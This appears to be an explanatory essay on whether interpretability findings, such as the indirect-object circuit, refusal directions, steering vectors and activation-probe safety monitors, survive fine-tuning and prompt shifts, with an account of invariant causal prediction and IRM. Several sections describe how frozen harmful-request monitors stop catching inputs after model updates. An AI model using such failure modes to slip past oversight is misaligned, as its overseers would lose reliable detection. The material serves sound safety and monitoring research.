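# Testing whether mechanisms found inside AI models persist under fine-tuning and distribution shift

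## What does it mean for a mechanism inside a model to stay the same?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given behaviour, described by its parts and what each part does. Most findings about mechanisms come from one version of one model and one set of prompts. They may no longer hold after developers train the model further, compress it, or use it on untested prompts.

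In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained small classifiers for each of two released chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations. Duan then changed the models while keeping the classifiers and test prompts fixed. In some runs, Duan fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests or strip personal information from text. In others, Duan stored their weights at lower precision.

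A company that uses such a classifier as a safety monitor needs to know whether it still catches harmful requests. A researcher who has worked out how the model recognises those requests wants to know whether the model still does it that way. The monitor can stop working while the researcher's explanation remains true, or keep working after the explanation has become false.

### The parts of a transformer

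Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. Each layer adds something to that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

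$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h$ is the running vector, called the residual stream, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $f$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The MLP works on one position at a time, using two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

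Heads and MLP layers are components, meaning parts of the network in which a researcher can intervene. A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out a task. The values that components produce on a particular input are activations, and a feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as "this text is French". Models seem to hold more features than their vectors have dimensions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that tries to untangle them. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions, and its training minimises

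$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(h)\|_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $f(h)$ lists how much of each direction went into it. The left-hand term penalises poor copies, while the other keeps most of the list at zero.

Duan's classifiers are probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a set of weights, sums the results and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate the limits of this method. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal or that later parts of the model use what the probe found.

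Researchers intervene on a model to learn what it uses. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is", then on "The capital city of Italy is", and then repeats the French run with one component's activation taken from the Italian one. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that the answer depends on. Joshi and colleagues also caution that such a result holds for the prompts and interventions tested, and does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

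### The indirect object circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examined how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logits differed by 3.56 on average.

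Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 heads. At the end of the chain, name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) make them attend less to "John" by passing on which name occurred twice and where it first appeared. That information comes from heads active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads link it directly to the first "John", while induction heads do so indirectly, using information that previous token heads have stored at the word after the first "John". Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely.

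When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup name movers, heads that normally contribute little, took over the copying. An ablation that changes almost nothing is therefore weak evidence that the component wasn't contributing, since other components may have replaced it.

How well does a circuit account for the behaviour? The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the full model's task performance that the circuit reproduces on its own. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

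$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is a performance measure such as the logit difference, $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $\emptyset$ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the empty network. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average output on sentences containing three unrelated names, and the logit difference came out 0.46 below the full 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

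The 87% figure depends partly on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the same circuit by ablating the connections outside it instead of whole heads, and got a median score well over 100%. Anyone who compares faithfulness before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same ablation both times. The ratio also doesn't measure how strong the behaviour is. If fine-tuning halved all three quantities in the formula, the behaviour would be half as strong but $f$ would not change.

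### How models and their inputs change

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters trained, in this or other kinds of training. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. Duan's adapters had rank 16, so $BA$ could alter each matrix along at most 16 independent directions. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Quantization involves no training and stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, with fewer bits, which perturbs every computation a little.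 QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model.

All of these give the model new weights, but a finding can also fail when only the prompts change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that existing kinds of probe, trained on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests, did not generalize to very long ones. The IOI circuit might also fail on other prompts, since the sentences used to study it came from just 15 templates. Duan's experiment tests only the effect of new weights, because it keeps the prompts the same.

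In practice, fine-tuning and distribution shift tend to happen together. A firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts and then releases it to lawyers has changed both the weights and the prompts. If its monitor starts to miss things, the firm can't tell from the failure alone which change caused it. It would have to run the old model on the lawyers' prompts and the new model on the old prompts to find out.

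### Four things that can persist

"The mechanism persists" can mean that the same components matter, that some component still fills each role in the computation, that the same directions carry the information, or that the causal effects are as large as before. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

The roles in a mechanism can stay the same while different components fill them. Suppose someone fine-tunes GPT-2 small on leases. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the original name movers, now copies defined terms such as "the Lessee", and a head in layer 10 that used to do something else now copies people's names. The model still finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other one. A researcher who ablates head 9.9, sees no effect on the prediction of "Mary" and concludes that the mechanism is gone would be wrong, because the model still runs the same algorithm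 and only the list of heads needs updating.

Something similar happens during pre-training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the small model Pythia-160m through 300 billion tokens of training. One head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the team's measures of the IOI algorithm as a whole stayed steady. This is evidence that a role can pass from one component to another, but it is only a hint about what fine-tuning does, which they did not study.

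Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models fill the same roles without a written description of those roles. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact, and then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they don't, the models count as equivalent. On IOI, different sizes of Pythia matched one another, and so did different sizes of GPT-2, but the average match between the two families was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into the other's. A rotation is a linear transformation, so two models could pass this test and still hold the same information in different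 directions.

A frozen probe can fail after fine-tuning even if the model's activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as before. For example, suppose each activation has just two numbers, with harmless prompts at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (2, 0), and a probe flags any prompt whose first number is above 1.5. If fine-tuning rotates the harmful direction by 60 degrees, harmful prompts move to about (1, 1.73). The two groups are as far apart as before, and a new probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) would separate them just as well, but the old probe scores every harmful prompt at 1 and misses them all. Lowering its threshold to 0.5 would fix this, but after a 90-degree rotation the old probe would score both groups at 0 and no threshold would separate them. Duan's results are consistent with this explanation, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of what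 the frozen ones had lost.

Refusal is an example of a direction that moves. Researchers often estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) re-estimated this direction during instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted in all three models examined, fastest in the early stages. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two changes that would affect a frozen probe's output in much the same way. The region of activation space associated with refusal may rotate, or it may stay in place while the activations for harmful prompts move out of it. Retraining the probe is a natural remedy for rotation, but it is less certain to help in the second case, because the activations for harmful prompts may have moved closer to those for harmless ones.

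Angle and distance don't show how much a direction affects behaviour. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore takes three measurements at each stage of training: the length of the refusal vector, its angle to the original, and the change in refusals after ablating the direction re-extracted from the model at that stage. A direction could keep its angle and length even though ablating it prevented fewer refusals than before, for instance because a second pathway had also begun to produce them.

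### What monitors, steering vectors and explanations need

A safety monitor based on a frozen probe needs the direction to persist. The probe only reads the information, so it doesn't matter which head writes it or whether the model acts on it. The probe's scores must also stay the same size, because the monitor's threshold is fixed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that after one update, the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The size of the probe's scores can change without any change in causal effect.

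Engineers add a steering vector to a model's residual stream to alter its behaviour, for example to make refusals more likely. The vector keeps working only if its direction still has the intended meaning and its causal effect is still large enough. Upstream components matter little because the engineer supplies the signal directly, but downstream components must still respond to it. A vector can also keep only part of its effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B also helped the base version, but gave only 28% of the gain that the base version got from vectors trained for it.

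An explanation still holds only if the roles persist and still account for most of the behaviour, which is what faithfulness measures. Whether it holds also depends on how much it claims. "The model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one" would still be true if every head in the circuit were replaced and every direction rotated. The more specific claim "Head 9.9 copies the name" is no longer true in the lease example, so an engineer who relied on it to edit the fine-tuned model would change the wrong part.

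## How can stability across environments reveal a cause?

Causal-discovery methods compare data from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or experimental conditions, to find relations that are the same in all of them. They use this stability to identify a mechanism, whereas researchers studying fine-tuning start with a mechanism they have already found and check whether it survived.

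A variable Y responds to its direct causes in the same way even when someone changes those causes, or anything else apart from Y itself, while its relation to other variables may shift. A relation that shifts is therefore not the full causal account of Y, but one that stays the same across many such changes might be.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It starts from a structural equation model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some random noise of its own. In the linear case,

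$$X_j = \sum_k \beta_{jk} X_k + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\beta_{jk}$ is non-zero only if $X_k$ is a direct cause of $X_j$, and no chain of causes leads back to where it started. An intervention changes one or more of these equations, for example by fixing a variable's value or making its noise larger. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables the interventions hit, only which environment each data point came from.

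One variable is the target, Y. The invariance assumption is that some set of predictors $S^*$ satisfies

$$Y^e = X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F_\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^e \perp X^e_{S^*}$$

in every environment $e$. The coefficients $\gamma^*$, which are zero outside $S^*$, and the noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ must be the same everywhere, and the noise must be independent of the predictors in $S^*$. The predictors themselves can have any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y meet this condition if no environment intervenes on Y and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

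$S^*$ is unknown, so ICP tests every possible set of predictors $S$. For each set, the null hypothesis $H_{0,S}$ is that a regression of $Y$ on the variables in $S$ has the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. A quick version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) have the same mean and variance in each environment.

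Peters and colleagues applied the test to gene activity measured in normal yeast strains and in strains with one gene deleted. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more in the deletion strains, so the test rejected the empty set of predictors. Once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passed.

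Often several sets pass. ICP returns only the variables that all of them have in common:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S:\ H_{0,S}\ \text{not rejected}} S$$

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every variable in $\hat S$ belongs to $S^*$. This is because whenever the test accepts $S^*$, that set is one of those intersected to form $\hat S$, so $\hat S$ contains only variables in $S^*$. Only the test of $S^*$ has to be correct, so ICP needs no correction for the number of sets it tries.

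In simulations with 100 different settings, ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below 5%, while every rival method reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was the best method for finding the complete set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits noise that isn't normally distributed.

### A worked example

Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$. The variance of $X_1$ is $v$, and both noises have variance 1. In environment A, $v = 1$, and in environment B, $v = 4$. Environment C is like A except that the noise in $X_2$ has variance 4. With unlimited data, the regressions of $Y$ give the following results.

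| Predictors | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y is 2 | variance of Y is 5 | variance of Y is 2 |
| $X_1$ | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 |
| $X_2$ | slope 2/3 | slope 5/6 | slope 1/3 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | weights 0.5 and 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5 | weights 0.8 and 0.2 |

With only environments A and B, the empty set fails because Y varies more in B. The set $\{X_2\}$ fails because its slope changes. The slope is the variance of Y divided by the variance of $X_2$, or $(v+1)/(v+2)$, which rises from 2/3 in A to 5/6 in B. The set $\{X_1\}$ passes because Y is always $X_1$ plus the same noise.

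The set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ also passes, even though $X_2$ is an effect of Y. $X_1$ predicts Y and $X_2$ measures Y, each with an error of variance 1, so the best estimate of Y is their average, $(X_1 + X_2)/2$. Changing $v$ affects neither error, so the residual variance is 1/2 in both environments, and the set predicts Y better than $X_1$ alone. A researcher who picked the most accurate stable set would therefore mistake $X_2$ for a cause. ICP intersects $\{X_1\}$ with $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and correctly returns $\{X_1\}$.

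In environment C, $X_2$ is a noisier measurement of Y, so the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2 and the test rejects $\{X_1, X_2\}$. The answer is still $\{X_1\}$, which is now the only set that passes.

### When an environment acts on the target

ICP's most important assumption is that no environment changes how Y is produced. An environment D that is like A except that the noise in Y has variance 4 would violate this assumption. Compared with A, the residual variance given $X_1$ rises from 1 to 4. The weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ become 0.2 and 0.8 when both are used, the slope on $X_2$ alone rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. All four sets therefore fail and ICP returns nothing, although $X_1$ causes Y exactly as before. Fine-tuning can cause the same failure, because it may alter the computation whose causes the researcher is looking for.

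Peters and colleagues suggest a remedy for cases in which such interventions are rare. The researcher assumes that interventions acted on Y in at most $V$ environments, without knowing which, and accepts a set if it passes across some group of all but $V$ environments. With $V = 1$ in the example, $\{X_1\}$ passes across A, B and C, and no other set passes across any three of the four environments. The drawback is that the researcher has to guess $V$.

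A broader version of this idea is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a change of setting usually alters only a few of a system's mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. It doesn't require the target's mechanism to be one of the unchanged ones. To see how it can reveal causal direction, write the joint distribution of the example in causal order:

$$p(X_1, Y, X_2) = p(X_1)\,p(Y \mid X_1)\,p(X_2 \mid Y)$$

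Only the first factor changes between A and B. If we write the same distribution in reverse order, as $p(X_2)\,p(Y \mid X_2)\,p(X_1 \mid Y)$, all three factors change. The variance of $X_2$ goes from 3 to 6, the slope of Y on $X_2$ from 2/3 to 5/6, and the slope of $X_1$ on Y from 1/2 to 4/5. A researcher who didn't know the causal direction could count the changes under each order and prefer the order with the fewest.

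This works only if the researcher has measured the right variables. If they had measured only the sums $X_1 + Y$ and $Y + X_2$, a change in $v$ would alter every factor in either order, and counting the changed factors would favour neither. Whether real changes are sparse is also an empirical question. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) simulates environments whose shifts are sparse by design, so its simulations can't be used to estimate how common sparse shifts are elsewhere.

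### Hidden causes and stable relations that are not causal

Hidden variables can make ICP reject a true cause. Suppose that $Y = X_1 + H + \text{noise}$ and $X_1 = H + \text{noise}$, where H is hidden, the two noise terms are independent, and both H and the noise in Y have variance 1. If the noise in $X_1$ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, the slope of Y on $X_1$ falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the test rejects $\{X_1\}$. Yet the causal coefficient of 1 leaves a stable remainder, because $Y - X_1$ has variance 2 in both environments.

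Peters and colleagues use this fact in a weaker test, which looks for any coefficients that make the remainder's distribution the same in every environment. The test keeps the 95% guarantee as long as the environments don't differ in H. But ordinary regression can't find these coefficients, and searching for them takes computing time that in general grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

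The danger is greater when the hidden cause differs between environments. Imagine a study of storms in several regions that records barometer readings but not air pressure. Average pressure differs between regions, and good barometers measure it almost perfectly. The relation between readings and storms would be the same everywhere, while storm rates would differ. ICP would therefore reject the empty set of predictors and identify the reading as a cause, even though moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. An environment with some broken barometers would expose the mistake, but the study might not include one.

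Stable sets can also contain variables that are not direct causes of Y, even when the researcher has measured everything. Suppose that Z causes $X_1$ in the worked example. Once $X_1$ is known, Z adds no information about Y, so $\{X_1, Z\}$ passes in every environment that leaves Y's mechanism unchanged. Patel proves that if the environments are varied enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, direct or indirect. The direct causes are the smallest such set but not the only one. In Patel's simulations with eight variables, the test accepted 92% to 100% of the sets consisting of the true causes and one harmless extra variable.

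ICP drops Z from its answer because $\{X_1\}$ is stable without it. Someone who tests only $\{X_1, Z\}$ and finds it stable can't conclude that Z matters, because they haven't tested $\{X_1\}$ alone.

In Patel's theorem, "varied enough" combines two requirements. Some environments must change the causes of Y in a way that rules out any set missing a cause, as B does in the worked example. Others must disturb the effects of Y, as C does, to rule out any set that includes an effect. A study can easily meet one requirement and not the other.

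Researchers should also divide the data into environments by something that the target, Y, doesn't influence, such as the year a patient entered hospital. If the target is recovery, grouping patients by whether they recovered would itself change the relation between recovery and its causes.

### Why the answer is often empty

If all the environments are alike, every relation is stable, including the one with no predictors. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) keeps only the predictors shared by every set that passes its stability test, so when the empty set passes, ICP identifies no causes. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's main practical weaknesses, along with low statistical power and the need to test all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ predictors, which is more than a million subsets for 20 predictors.

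The effects of differences between environments can also cancel out. Peters and colleagues give a case in which Y is the sum of two causes and some noise, and the second cause equals minus the first plus noise. One environment sets the first cause to zero and another sets the second to zero. If the two causes' noise terms have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set passes despite two interventions on true causes. Patel's simulations include a less contrived version, in which Y levels off once its inputs are large. A big shift in one cause then pushes Y onto the flat part of the curve, where shifts in the other causes no longer affect it. As this problem went from absent to severe, the average overlap between ICP's answer and the true set of causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

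Small samples have a similar effect because they weaken the test. A weak test fails to reject many sets that are not invariant, and each wrongly accepted set can remove true causes from the intersection. Patel simulated 1,000 candidate variables with four true causes and first narrowed them down to about ten. With a sample size of 500, the test accepted on average 25 of the 210 possible sets of four, and the intersection was empty. With 2,000, it accepted four of them, and ICP recovered some of the true causes with no false positives. An empty result is therefore not evidence that Y has no causes among the candidates.

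The guarantee against false positives also depends on the test. In one of Patel's comparisons, where the intended rate was 5%, two plausible test designs wrongly rejected the true set of causes in 49% and 100% of runs. The design Patel adopted did so in 6% to 9% of runs, depending on the kind of mechanism. The worst design estimates which environment a data point came from, given its predictors, and when the shifts between environments are large, the predictors identify the environment almost with certainty. The large shifts that make invariance informative can therefore also make it harder to test.

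Madaleno and colleagues avoid searching over subsets. They estimate each predictor's coefficient in every environment at once and keep the predictors whose coefficients are clearly non-zero and nearly constant. Their method scales better but loses the protection of the intersection. On environments A and B of the worked example, it would keep $X_2$, because its weight is 0.5 in both.

### Invariant risk minimization

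ICP needs a list of candidate causes, which some data don't provide. For example, the pixels of a photograph don't cause anyone to call it a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) discusses a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training photos stand on grass and most camels on sand. It fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows from one country are on grass and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between countries, and a learning method could use that variation to discard the link.

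Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does this by learning a representation $\Phi$ of the input together with a predictor $w$ that uses it. The predictor has to be the best possible one in every environment at the same time:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average prediction error in environment $e$. This problem is very hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a version called IRMv1, which fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty in each environment for how much a small change in $w$ would reduce the error.

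IRM requires less stability than ICP. For the usual error measures, only the average of Y given the representation must be the same in every environment, so the noise in Y can vary. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with the causal chain from the worked example, but let the noise in Y change between environments. ICP's test of the residuals then rejects the true cause, but the slope on $X_1$ remains 1 and IRM can still find that cause.

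On environments A and B, however, IRM does worse than ICP. IRM selects the most accurate stable predictor and has no equivalent of ICP's intersection. It therefore selects $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, which is optimal in both environments and has half the squared error of $X_1$ alone. In environment C, the squared error of this predictor would be 1.25, while that of $X_1$ would still be 1, and the gap would widen as $X_2$ became noisier. IRM would have to be trained on C as well to give $X_2$ no weight.

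According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem of the original IRM paper covers the case in which both the representation and the predictor are linear. If the training environments are diverse enough, a predictor that is invariant across them is also invariant in all others. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. In this model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others, called environmental features, varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, it relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training error than the right one.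 Images have many environmental features and most datasets have few environments, so image datasets will usually not meet this condition.

Their non-linear result is more damaging. They construct a predictor that is nearly optimal under IRMv1 and almost indistinguishable from the right one on the training data. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and it gets almost everything wrong where the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed. A predictor can therefore score well on the training environments without being invariant.

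Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that their stable features could be either causes or effects of the label, and that the data alone would look the same in both cases. So even when IRM succeeds, it finds a stable predictor, which may not be a cause.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) raises another objection. In Patel's summary, it argues that the penalty in IRMv1, the practical approximation of IRM, may not capture invariance as intended. Patel also notes that researchers have often been unable to reproduce IRM's reported advantage over ordinary training.

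Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, has largely accepted the empirical criticism, writing in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that there was limited evidence that IRM worked better than ordinary training. Lopez-Paz blames this on the optimisation, which was so difficult that researchers had to use approximations, and on the labels, which contain little information. For example, the label "cow" contains little information about how a classifier should recognise a cow.

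The proposed alternative is to look for invariance in the longer outputs of language models. A model would answer the same question from several perspectives, such as those of three medical specialists, and then extract what the answers have in common. This proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it does not answer the main objection, that someone still has to supply sufficiently different environments. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that one model's answers are not independent sources, so errors common to all of its training data would look invariant.

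### How few environments can be enough

In favourable cases ICP needs only two environments. Peters and colleagues show that intervening on one cause of Y can reveal all of Y's causes, provided every other cause of Y acts directly on that one. Their more general guarantees assume either an intervention on each variable except Y or one environment that disturbs the noise of all those variables at once.

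More recently, researchers have tried to recover the entire causal graph instead of the causes of one target. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proved that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify a graph of any size, even if the mechanisms are non-linear. The proof assumes that all noise is Gaussian (normally distributed) and that the auxiliary environments rescale it. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, removed the Gaussian requirement. They compare the base environment to the control group of a natural experiment and the auxiliary ones to treatment groups.

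Their argument finds the variables that cause nothing else and removes them one at a time. Let $s$ be the noise terms, $x$ the observed variables and $f$ the function that turns one into the other. The log-density of the data in environment $e$ is

$$\log p^e(x) = \log p^e(s) + \log |J_{f^{-1}}(x)|$$

where the last term describes how $f$ stretches or compresses space. Since $f$ is the same in every environment, subtracting one environment from another removes that term. Now take the derivative of the difference with respect to a variable at the end of the causal chain. The result is a product of two factors. One depends on the mechanism and the other on how that variable's own noise changed.

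If the researcher does this for both auxiliary environments and divides one result by the other, the mechanism's factor cancels. The remaining ratio depends only on the last variable's own noise, which is independent of all the other variables. For a variable in the middle of the chain, the ratio generally depends on other variables. The researcher can therefore find a last variable by testing for independence, remove it, and repeat.

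The assumptions are demanding. There must be no hidden common causes, causal loops or selection bias. The function $f$ must be invertible, so that the data determine the noise exactly, and the distribution of every noise term must shift in both auxiliary environments. Montagna and Locatello present the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory, and tested it only on synthetic data, with 3,000 observations per environment. On a scale where 0 is a perfect causal order and 1 the worst, its average error rose from about 0.1 with three variables to about 0.3 with twenty. That was still much better than a random order, whereas the rival methods did no better than random.

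Montagna and Locatello's setting requires the noise in Y to change across environments, but ICP requires it to stay the same. No collection of environments can satisfy both, so these results don't mean that three environments are enough for ICP. Environments A, B and C let ICP identify $X_1$ as the cause of Y, but the new theorem doesn't cover them because the noise in Y has variance 1 in all three. The theorem also needs environments in which something about every variable has changed, whereas under sparse mechanism shift usually only a few mechanisms change.

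## How does the invariance test carry over to the inside of a network?

Researchers can apply invariant causal prediction (ICP) to a network by choosing counterparts for its target, predictors and environments.

| In causal discovery | Inside a network |
|---|---|
| Target Y | An output score, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" |
| Predictors | The activations of components, such as the outputs of attention heads |
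| Environment | A family of prompts, or a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) |
| Noise in Y | The contributions of components outside the chosen set |

For the indirect object circuit, ICP would test whether the outputs of the name mover heads predict the logit difference the same way in sentences about shops as in sentences about leases.

The last row of the table needs explaining. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network as a chain of causes. The input $X$ determines the first layer's activations, $H_1 = f_1(X)$. These determine the second layer's activations, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, which determine the score, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. Nothing inside the network is random, so the same input always gives the same activations and score. If a few components don't predict the score exactly, the remaining variation comes from components the researcher left out.

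### Watching and intervening

ICP's own test is observational. It asks whether the score $m$ has the same distribution in every environment $e$, given the activations $a_C$ of a circuit $C$:

$$p(m \mid a_C, e) = p(m \mid a_C, e') \quad \text{for all } e, e'$$

Inside a network, researchers can also intervene on the circuit by ablating or patching it, then check whether the effect has the same sign and a similar size in every environment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the effect of patching on a given prompt as the score in the normal run minus the score in the run with replaced activations.

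The observational and interventional tests can disagree. Suppose the logit difference is $a + b$, the sum of the outputs of two heads in the same layer. In one family of prompts, $b$ equals $0.5a$ plus unrelated variation, and in another, $b$ is unrelated to $a$. Regressing the logit difference on $a$ then gives a slope of 1.5 in the first family and 1 in the second, so $\{a\}$ fails the observational test. But $\{a\}$ passes the interventional test, because raising $a$ by 1 raises the logit difference by 1 in both families.

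Both heads read the same prompt, so the prompt is a common cause of $a$ and $b$. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) examines how hidden common causes, and hidden variables on the path from a predictor to the target, can make ICP's test fail. A small circuit usually leaves out components of both kinds, such as an early head that feeds both the circuit and the score, or a late MLP that passes on the circuit's output.

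The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a third head always outputs the sum $a + b$, but no later component uses that output. The head passes the observational test because its output matches the score exactly in every prompt family, but ablating it changes nothing.

### Why whole layers always pass

In Asiaee's network, the last hidden state $H_2$ determines the score $Y$ through $f_3$. If the weights are fixed, $f_3$ is the same for every prompt, so $H_2$ passes the observational test on any prompts, including those the model gets wrong. The first layer $H_1$ passes too, because $Y = f_3(f_2(H_1))$. ICP keeps only the variables that appear in every passing set, and since $\{H_1\}$ and $\{H_2\}$ have none in common, it would return no causes.

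A new prompt family can't separate a direct cause of the score from an indirect one, because it intervenes only on $X$ and leaves the equations for $H_1$, $H_2$ and $Y$ unchanged. An ablation can, because it changes the equation of a variable inside the network. If the researcher adds an environment in which the second layer is partly ablated, $H_1$ no longer predicts the score in the same way, but $H_2$ still does.

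The observational test is therefore informative only for sets small enough that they could fail it. It is a substantial claim that the outputs of a few name mover heads predict the logit difference equally well everywhere, since the other components could easily make the prediction worse in some settings. But as the example with $a$ and $b$ shows, they can do this without any change in what the name movers do.

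### When the environments are checkpoints

Fine-tuning all the weights changes $f_3$, which breaks ICP's assumption that no environment acts on the target (Patel calls this assumption modularity). Strictly speaking, no set of activations then passes the test. If a LoRA adapter leaves $f_3$ unchanged, the last hidden state still passes trivially, as before, even if the model now does the task in a completely different way. Neither result shows whether the mechanism survived.

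A more useful question is which mechanisms shifted, and by how much. Joshi and colleagues borrow a distinction from work on learning causal variables. Under cause variability, the inputs to a mechanism change while the mechanism stays fixed. Under mechanism variability, the mechanism changes while its inputs stay fixed. Running new prompts through the old weights is a case of cause variability. Running old prompts through new weights is a case of mechanism variability only for the first layer that training changed, because every later layer also receives different inputs. For example, a change in layer 5 can make a head in layer 9 behave differently even if the head's own weights stayed the same.

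Researchers can distinguish a change in a component from a change in its inputs by feeding the same stored activations to the old and new versions of the component and comparing the outputs. Someone who studies hospitals can't do this. Patching activations from one version of a model into another builds on the same idea.

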